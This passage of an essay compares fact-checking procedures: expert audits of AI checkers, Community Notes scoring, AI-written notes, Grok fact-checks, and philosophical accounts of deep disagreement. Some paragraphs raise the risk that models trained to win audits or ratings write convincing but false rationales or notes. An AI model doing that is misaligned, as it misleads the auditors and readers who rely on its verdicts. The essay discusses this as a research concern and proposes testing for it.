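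Huang and colleagues tested the procedure on reports that AI systems wrote after searching many sources. Each PhD student judged 40 claims from each of three reports in their own specialty. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by planting an error in a real sentence, such as dropping a qualifier or reversing cause and effect. The students knew there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

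Working alone, they got 60.8 percent of the hidden claims right. They then audited three challengers in turn, without being told how good each one was. The first was SmolAgents, a general search program running on GPT-4.1. The second and third were versions of the researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 and then on GPT-5. Their own accuracy rose to 80.4 percent after the first audit, 85.3 percent after the second and 90.9 percent after the third.

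Huang and colleagues also report that a wrong challenger misled the experts in 2.8 percent of cases. That figure comes from the audit of SmolAgents alone. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of claims:

| Expert at first | Challenger | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
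| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The 2.8 percent is 4 claims out of 143. But the expert was right and the challenger wrong on only 23 claims, so the challenger misled the expert in 17 percent of the cases where it could have. The larger weakness, shown in the last row, is that no audit corrected a mistake that the expert and the challenger had both made. There were 16 such claims, more than half of the 28 errors that remained after that round.

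### How good is 90.9 percent?

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained a planted error, so answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 83.9 percent. The experts working alone scored far below that baseline, and after three audits they exceeded it by only 7 points.

The improvement still has some value, because the experts didn't know the proportions, and rejecting every claim would have failed on the ordinary claims, most of which were supported. But a challenger could raise the score simply by making experts more suspicious. The final score of 90.9 percent leaves 13 errors. If all of them fell on the 23 supported claims, the experts would have wrongly rejected more than half of the true statements. Separate scores for supported and unsupported claims would show whether the experts became better at judging claims or only more suspicious.

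The comparison between checkers needs a similar baseline. Going by the paper's figures, about 59 percent of the 621 claims in the full test set are supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would score about 59 percent. SAFE and VeriScore scored below that, at 55.9 and 52.5 percent, while DeepFact-Eval, running on the same model, scored 83.4 percent.

SAFE's result partly reflects the researchers' decision to count a whole sentence as unsupported if any claim SAFE took from it failed. SAFE also uses short search results, while DeepFact-Eval uses documents and follow-up questions about them, which costs $1.16 per claim.

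DeepFact-Eval had another advantage because some labels in the final version were its own proposals, made as the challenger in two of the three audits. SAFE could not dispute any labels, because the researchers opened an audit only for a checker that beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. A checker that searched differently might have had good objections to some labels without qualifying for an audit. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated revisions could tune the collection to the challengers' tendencies, and they plan for experts to review it again whenever more than 5 percent of the verdicts have changed.

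Results on other collections are somewhat reassuring. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 82.0 percent of the labels in Factcheck-Bench, an older set of claims from chatbot answers. After experts reviewed the disagreements, its estimated accuracy rose to 93.0 percent. But reviewing only disagreements can raise the estimate and never lower it, because any claims that the checker and the label both got wrong still count as correct.

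Choosing the better rationale could also reward persuasion. An auditor who has no time to repeat the search must judge a rationale partly by how thorough and coherent it seems. In this study, the experts sided with the challenger in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they had been wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 where it was wrong and they had been right, so they were responding to something correlated with the truth. But the challengers were all trying to be accurate. Developers who trained a model to win audits might get one that wrote convincing rationales for false labels, as debaters can learn to exploit a judge. Researchers could test for this by adding challengers instructed to argue for wrong labels.

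Requiring two auditors to agree gave little extra protection, and it blocked some good revisions as well as some bad ones. When Huang and colleagues accepted a change only if an expert and a program both approved it, accuracy rose from 86 to 88 percent after the second audit but fell from 90.9 to 90.2 percent after the third.

The audits took fairly little of the experts' time. The first round of labelling took about two thirds of it, and the last audit took under 6 percent, because fewer claims were in dispute by then. Auditing a random three quarters of the disputes would have given 89.5 percent instead of 90.9.

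### Community Notes

Audit-then-Score relies on an auditor whom everyone accepts, but Community Notes, on X (formerly Twitter), does not. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The basic version of the scoring program predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, from this formula:

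predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- i_u is how generous the rater u is in general.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the note's. The program works both out from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics.
- i_n is the helpfulness that remains once viewpoint has been accounted for. The note appears if i_n reaches about 0.4.

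When a rater and a note have viewpoints with the same sign, their product is positive, so the formula predicts a good rating, and such a rating does little to raise the note's score, i_n. The program chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values that is about five times as heavy for i_n as for the note's viewpoint, f_n. As a result, it tends to attribute a note's ratings to one-sided popularity when that could explain them.

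Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and they belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. The table leaves out the penalty for notes A and B, where it would make little difference.

| Note | Ratings | Rated helpful | f_n | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 from each camp, with 80% and 70% helpful | 75% | 0.05 | 0.55 | Yes |
| B | 90 from one camp, all helpful; 10 from the other, none helpful | 90% | 0.50 | 0.30 | No |
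| C | 50 from one camp, all helpful | 100% | 0.67 | 0.13 | No |

Note B has more approval than note A, but nearly all its raters come from one camp. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for a member of that camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for a member of the other, which matches the ratings. A camp therefore can't get a note accepted by sending more raters. For note C, any values of i_n and f_n that add up to 0.8 would fit the ratings equally well, and the penalty makes the model favour viewpoint as the explanation.

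Agreement across camps doesn't guarantee that a note is true. Landlords and tenants might both find a note helpful even if it gave the outdated 7 percent figure for the rise in San Francisco's rents, if none of them had seen the later slides. An accurate note can also stay hidden permanently because one camp dislikes it. Most notes never reach the threshold, and it is hardest to reach for notes on the most divisive claims.

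Defenders reply that the formula selects notes for readers and was never meant to measure truth. It still tends to remove falsehoods that flatter one side, because the other side has a motive to look for the error. Matthew Allen and colleagues provided some evidence for this in *JAMA* in 2024, reporting that about 97 percent of roughly 200 published notes on COVID-19 vaccines were accurate. The study examined only published notes, so it supports trusting a visible note but not assuming that a post without one is accurate.

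### Notes written by AI

In July 2025, X began a pilot in which programs could also write notes. Developers connect a language model to the system, and the model proposes notes on posts where users have requested them. X labels these notes as AI-written. People still rate them, and the same formula determines which ones appear.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), by a group that included members of X's team, argues for this division of labour. Programs can cover far more posts than volunteers can, and the ratings can be used to train models to write better notes. The main danger the paper identifies is that models will learn to write notes that people find helpful whether or not they are accurate. This is a serious worry because, in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

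The number of notes is another problem, because the formula requires ratings from both camps and volunteers have limited time. If programs write ten times as many notes, each note gets fewer raters or less of their attention, and they may miss an error that a careful reader would have caught. Several notes from different developers' programs may also share a mistake because the programs use the same model.

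### Asking Grok

Many X users skip the notes and tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, in a reply to ask whether a post is true. Grok answers in public, usually within minutes. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied about 1.7 million such requests to Grok and to Perplexity's account on X. When users asked both about the same post, the two agreed a little over half the time. In about one case in seven, one called the post true and the other false.

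The researchers also compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. About 55 percent of Grok's ratings matched the professionals', who matched one another 64 percent of the time. Grok's result is therefore much closer to the professionals' own rate of agreement than to a perfect score. Grok did better through the developers' channel than on X, so tests like Full Fact's, which used that channel, may overstate its reliability for people who ask on X.

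In a survey experiment in the same study, reading a chatbot's fact-check moved people's beliefs towards the truth. But when participants knew the answer came from Grok, their reactions depended on their party, so a checker's reputation can determine whose errors it corrects.

Grok can also contradict itself on a single event. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined its answers during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. When users asked about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, Grok sometimes confirmed the damage and sometimes denied it, in replies minutes apart. Each user saw one confident answer and couldn't tell from it that someone else had just received the opposite.

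### Who can contest a verdict

| Procedure | Who may contest a verdict | What they must submit | Who decides | Record of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-check | Any reader | Normally, evidence of an error | The organisation's editors | A published correction, if the editors agree |
| Audit-then-Score | A checker that qualifies for an audit | A new label and a rationale with evidence | An expert or a program | Numbered versions and a change log |
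| Community Notes | Any enrolled volunteer | A rating, or a competing note | Raters from both camps, through the formula | Public data on notes, ratings and status |
| Asking Grok on X | Any user | Nothing | Grok | Separate replies, with no link between them |

Audit-then-Score works best when the disagreement comes from an error, because a challenger has to show where the existing rationale went wrong. It works less well when checkers disagree about the standard of evidence. If one side accepts a p-value of 0.053 and the other doesn't, both rationales may be sound, and the label will reflect the auditor's own standard. Community Notes avoids this choice by showing no note when opposing camps don't agree on one, so readers can't tell whether a note was wrong, unpopular or never written.

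Asking Grok is the easiest but least useful way to contest a verdict, because Grok may give a new answer to a user who objects without offering any evidence. A record of changes would help most here, because someone who read last week that the airport had been destroyed won't learn that the answer has changed unless they ask again.

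## When the parties disagree about what evidence is

In a deep disagreement, the parties dispute a claim and also differ on what counts as evidence or how to weigh it. For example, one person says that the earth is about 4.5 billion years old and cites the dating of rocks, while another says that it is about 6,000 years old and cites the Bible. A checker can publish its standard of evidence beside its verdict, but that gives the second person no reason to accept the standard.

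### Fogelin's argument

Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, starts with two people arguing about whether to pick up the fish last or go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can argue because both know the local roads and both prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream. People also need shared ways of settling questions. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look in the record book. Even calling someone "pig-headed" assumes common ground, because it means they are resisting reasons they would accept if they had less at stake.

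From such examples Fogelin builds a short argument:

1. Arguing requires shared beliefs and preferences, and shared ways of settling questions.
2. In some disputes, the parties lack this background because their "framework propositions" clash. These are the underlying principles that guide what they accept as a reason.
3. Argument therefore cannot settle those disputes rationally.

In a deep disagreement, both parties may be careful, consistent and unbiased. A heated or endless dispute isn't necessarily deep, since one party may just be stubborn. Fogelin's main example is abortion. The two sides can agree on when a fetus has a heartbeat and brain waves, and even on the sanctity of human life, but still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. He doubts that discussing the framework propositions directly would help, because each belongs to a whole system of beliefs and ways of living,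 and he thinks that only persuasion remains in the end.

Turner and Wright point out that this conflates two claims: that argument cannot settle a dispute, and that people cannot resolve it rationally at all. Someone could, for example, sensibly change their mind because of an experience, without hearing an argument.

### Can the parties suspend judgement?

Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, objected early on that Fogelin's pessimism was unnecessary. Henderson (2020) explains in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* that Lugg thought retreating to neutral ground was only one way to argue. People can also reveal hidden weaknesses in each other's views, or find them in their own. Dana Phillips argued in 2008 that the parties need only share rules of procedure. A creationist and a geologist could agree to answer questions and not to misquote each other, even if they agreed on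 little else.

These replies weaken the claim that argument is impossible. But Fogelin also states his claim as a matter of degree, and Henderson defends that version. The less the parties share, the harder it is for them to argue, until in practice they can't. Common ground they can't identify doesn't help them.

Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, instead denies that frameworks are beyond reason. He imagines two people who disagree about which team won baseball's 1955 World Series and find two equally trustworthy encyclopedias that contradict each other. Until they have a reason to prefer one, both should suspend judgement. This resolves their disagreement, because neither believes what the other denies, but it doesn't settle which team won. Feldman thinks framework propositions work the same way. The evidence as a whole supports such a proposition,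 counts against it or is neutral, and both parties should believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement accordingly. If they disagree about what supports what, they can discuss that too.

Henderson replies that suspending judgement resolves very little. In one of Fogelin's cases, supporters of racial quotas assume that groups can have moral claims, and opponents assume that only individuals can. If both sides suspend judgement, they agree only that groups either can or cannot have moral claims, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to adopt a quota. She takes Fogelin to be asking whether argument can increase what the parties agree on.

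Feldman's view also doesn't require everyone to suspend judgement about the age of the earth. If the evidence strongly favours one answer, both parties should accept it, and the dispute has a rational resolution even if one of them rejects it. That may be right, but it is little use to a geologist whose opponent ranks the geological evidence below scripture.

### Rules that cannot defend themselves

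Lynch explains in *Truth and Freedom* why the geologist is stuck. An epistemic principle is a rule about what it is rational to believe, or about which ways of forming beliefs are reliable, such as the rule that people can generally trust their senses. A principle is fundamental if every defence of it has to assume it at some point. An optician can use an eye chart to test one person's sight, but someone who doubts all eyesight has no reason to trust what anyone sees on the chart.

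Lynch's argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. To defend a principle against a challenge, a speaker must give a reason that the challenger could recognise as one, going by the challenger's own principles.
2. Every argument for a fundamental principle relies on that principle.
3. Someone who rejects the principle cannot recognise such an argument as a reason.
4. Nobody can therefore defend a fundamental principle against such a person with reasons for thinking that it is true.

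This is the circular branch of Agrippa's trilemma, applied to methods. Lynch's conclusion concerns only what people can offer one another. It leaves open whether some principles are better than others and whether anyone can know which are true. Carter (2016) similarly finds that circularity threatens attempts to justify epistemic principles but does not establish relativism, the view that such principles are correct only relative to a system of beliefs. Circular arguments may have some value to the person who makes them. According to Lynch and Silva's *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, the philosopher William Alston thought that such arguments could justify their conclusions, though he was uneasy about it.

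The argument also applies to a person who changes their mind. If Descartes adopts a fundamental principle on Tuesday that he did not hold on Monday, he cannot give his Monday self a reason for the change, so even he cannot see it as rational. Yet people do seem to adopt better methods for good reasons.

One explanation is that few disputed methods are fundamental. People can come to trust a new method if its results agree with those of an old one wherever both apply. Scientists tested radiocarbon dating on objects from ancient Egypt whose ages they already knew from historical records. Someone who trusted those records had a reason to trust the new method, at least for the same period, without assuming that it worked.

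### Commitments that rest on no evidence

Fogelin took the idea of a framework from Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose last notes appeared in 1969 as *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein thought that people can doubt some things only because they don't doubt others, much as a door turns on hinges that stay put. Philosophers now call these fixed points hinge commitments. *What is Deep Disagreement?* (Ranalli, 2018) lists several candidates, including the claims that memory is reliable and that the earth is more than three minutes old. A historian who dates a letter takes both for granted. She has not checked them, and any evidence she could offer for them would be less certain than they are.

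On this view, anyone who asks for evidence of a hinge commitment misunderstands its role. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Wittgenstein and deep disagreement* applies the idea to a creationist for whom the Bible's reliability about humankind and the cosmos is a hinge. Pritchard argues that hinge commitments are not ordinary beliefs. People who notice they have one do not start to doubt it, but they may feel an unease he calls "epistemic vertigo".

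Ranalli finds problems with both this account and the one based on fundamental epistemic principles. If evidence can't support or undermine hinge commitments, it is hard to explain why creationists and their critics both think they are presenting evidence. The account based on principles explains this better, but it doesn't cover deep moral disagreements, since the parties to those can agree about how to form beliefs.

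Hinges can also change. Around 1950, Wittgenstein gave the example of the conviction that nobody had ever been far from the earth. In 1968, three astronauts flew around the moon. People gave up the conviction because of evidence, even though it had once seemed too obvious to question. A defender of hinges could reply that physics and engineering had changed the surrounding beliefs first. Even so, people may later give up a commitment that nothing can change today.

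### Three disputes

Two economists disagree about whether San Francisco's 1994 law raised rents across the city. One trusts only natural experiments, such as Diamond and colleagues' comparison of buildings. That comparison did not measure citywide rents, so she thinks the question is open. The other also trusts economic models and accepts the companion paper's estimate of a 5 percent rise.

The two economists weigh evidence differently, but the disagreement is not very deep. Both accept the same data and statistics, and both think that a good model should predict things it was not built to fit. They could use the model to predict how rents changed when Massachusetts abolished rent control, and compare the prediction with the record. The first economist would have a reason to trust the model more if the prediction matched well, and the second would have a reason to trust it less if it matched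 badly.

In a second hypothetical case, a patient takes a supplement for joint pain because several friends felt better after taking it. Her doctor cites a trial in which researchers randomly gave people either the supplement or a dummy pill and found no difference between the two groups.

A patient who trusts testimony and a doctor who trusts trials may disagree less than they seem to, because a painkiller trial consists largely of testimony. The researchers have to ask people whether they hurt. Suppose the patient's supplement does nothing and joint pain eases by itself in 30 percent of people. If 1,000 people take it, 300 can honestly report that they felt better. The doctor can suggest that the patient also listen to the other 700, and to people who took nothing. If she agrees that their experience matters, she has accepted the main idea of a trial without giving up her trust in testimony.

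She might also object that the manufacturer's rivals paid for the trial, which someone can check, or that the trial excluded people her age, which could be a good reason to doubt that it applies to her. The disagreement is deep only if she holds that no comparison with other people could be evidence of whether the supplement works for her. Her reliance on friends makes that position hard to maintain.

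The creationist's case comes closest to Fogelin's description, but parts of it are ordinary factual disputes. In Ranalli's version, a man named Henry also believes that scientists have misled the public about the earth's age, and his opponent can ask for evidence of a conspiracy. People inferred the figure of 6,000 years by adding up lifespans and reigns in the Bible, and many Christians do not read the early chapters of Genesis as a chronology. Henry could therefore change his mind about the date without giving up his trust in scripture.

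Henry's opponent can also start from radiocarbon dating, which agrees with written records and has dated some remains to well over 6,000 years ago. Henry could answer that scripture outranks physical evidence about the distant past, however reliable the method is for later periods. Lynch notes that people like Henry rarely reject observation and experiment altogether, but rank them lower on certain subjects. The disagreement is deep if Henry can defend that ranking only from scripture and his opponent can defend the opposite ranking only from science.

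### How to tell

Ranalli mentions two signs of a deep disagreement: it spreads to many related claims, and it persists after both sides have explained their reasons. Party loyalty can produce the same signs, so two further questions help distinguish it from deep disagreement.

The first test is to ask each party which finding would change their mind. The economists can name one, and the patient probably can, but Henry may say that no rock or fossil could change his. The second is to check whether the parties keep to their rule when it favours the other side. Someone who accepts natural experiments when they show harm from rent control, but dismisses them when they show benefits for tenants, is biased in the ordinary sense. Pointing out the inconsistency is a normal argument, and it may work.

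Bad answers to both questions do not prove that a disagreement is deep. Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how the parties could know that they are in a deep disagreement. Common ground may exist even if nobody has found it yet, so a checker should treat the diagnosis as provisional.

### Verdicts under each party's standard

A checker that can't get the parties to agree on a standard of evidence can still give a separate verdict under each party's standard.

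| Claim | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 1994 law raised rents across San Francisco | Natural experiments only | Not enough evidence |
| The 1994 law raised rents across San Francisco | Natural experiments and economic models | Supported, at about 5 percent |
| The supplement eases joint pain | Reports from people who felt better | Supported |
| The supplement eases joint pain | The invented trial | Refuted |
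| The earth is about 6,000 years old | A literal chronology from the Bible, ranked above geology | Supported |
| The earth is about 6,000 years old | Observation and physical dating | Refuted |

People who disagree about the claims can agree on every row of the table and use it to decide where to look next. In the first pair of rows, the dispute is now about whether the models are good, which the economists know how to investigate.

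The main drawback is false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they are not. A reader who sees "supported" and "refuted" side by side could conclude that the age of the earth is an open question. Anyone could also get a "supported" verdict by inventing a standard that their claim meets, such as counting a relative's word as proof.

The checker can reduce both problems by naming its own standard, giving its own verdict first, and describing the other verdict only as what someone else's standard implies. It can also leave out standards that people apply inconsistently. But each of these choices requires a judgement about which standards deserve to be included. A checker that prints only its own standard and verdict avoids false balance, but it doesn't help a reader who rejects that standard.

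### Looking for a double crux

A crux is a belief that would change a person's position if they gave it up. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both. The Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method for finding one. Each person lists their cruxes, then they compare lists until they find a double crux and investigate that instead of the original claim.

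The economists' double crux could be "Models of this kind predict rents well in other cities." The patient and the doctor's could be "People who took nothing recovered just as often." Henry and his opponent may not find one, because whether Genesis gives a chronology is a crux only for Henry. His opponent would reject the date whatever Genesis said.

The method takes time and honesty, and many positions have no single crux. A person with five independent reasons to oppose rent control can lose one and barely change their mind. People may also be wrong about what would persuade them, and a language model's account of its own reasons is no more dependable. A user can test a model's stated crux by asking the question in two new conversations, including the supposedly decisive fact in only one, and comparing the answers. Even when the method brings two parties to agreement, they may be wrong,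 because both may have chosen a bad test.

### Agreeing on a rule before seeing the result

Lynch's own solution is to ask which methods people have practical reasons to adopt together, instead of looking for proof that a method is reliable. He describes a game in which players choose the methods that schools and public bodies will favour on another planet, where the players will then have to live. They do not know which methods are reliable there or what position in society they will hold. Lynch expects them to avoid methods that only an elite can use, since they might not belong to it, and to choose ones that anyone can apply and check, such as observation and experiment.

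In a review of Lynch's 2012 book *In Praise of Reason*, Whitcomb doubts that everyone would choose this way. A religious player might still prefer scripture out of respect for God. Whitcomb also notes that some absurd methods are public and repeatable, such as believing nothing regardless of the evidence. Lynch could answer that players would not choose a method that didn't help them plan their lives, but that comes close to judging the method by whether it works, which the game forbids.

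In a simpler version of the idea, people who want a claim checked agree on the sources, labels and threshold before they know the result. Suppose tenants and landlords agree to count a fall in San Francisco's renters as established only if the p-value is below 0.05. Diamond and colleagues' slides imply a value of about 0.053, so the verdict is "not enough evidence" and the landlords have to accept it. If the two sides had waited until they knew the result to choose a threshold, the landlords would have had a reason to argue for 0.1 and the tenants for 0.05.

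The agreement on what counts as evidence gives both sides a reason to abide by the verdict, but it doesn't make the verdict true. It also lets whoever writes the rule influence the verdict. A rule that admits only natural experiments would favor defenders of rent control, even though it sounds neutral. Such studies usually compare rent-controlled buildings with others nearby, so they reveal little about rents across a whole city, and the claim that rent control raises citywide rents would almost always end in "not enough evidence". Someone who already knows the research can predict this and propose the rule for that reason.

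The developer of an automatic checker usually writes the rule for what counts as evidence alone and applies it to every user. Requiring agreement across opposing camps, as Community Notes does, means that no single author decides, but it often produces no verdict.

### Is deep disagreement common?

Fogelin says that deep disagreements exist but need not be common. Lynch thinks the most divisive disputes, such as those over evolution, typically involve epistemic principles as well as facts. If he is right, specific facts should have little effect on people who hold firm views on such subjects.

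Experiments suggest that factual arguments often have an effect even when the parties seem to disagree about what evidence is. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that when a model answered the evidence believers gave for a conspiracy theory, their belief fell by about 20 percent on average. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debates helped COVID-19 sceptics about as much as people with mainstream views. These participants seem to have agreed with their opponents about what counts as evidence more than their opinions suggested.

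The average results can hide people who did not change their minds at all, and those people are the most likely to be in a deep disagreement. Both studies also concerned factual claims, so we can infer little from them about disputes like abortion. And models have also persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, so a change of mind doesn't prove that evidence caused it.

Given these experiments, a checker still has good reason to try specific facts before deciding that a dispute is deep. At worst, the attempt wastes a few minutes, while giving up on argument in a dispute that isn't deep would leave a correctable mistake in place.
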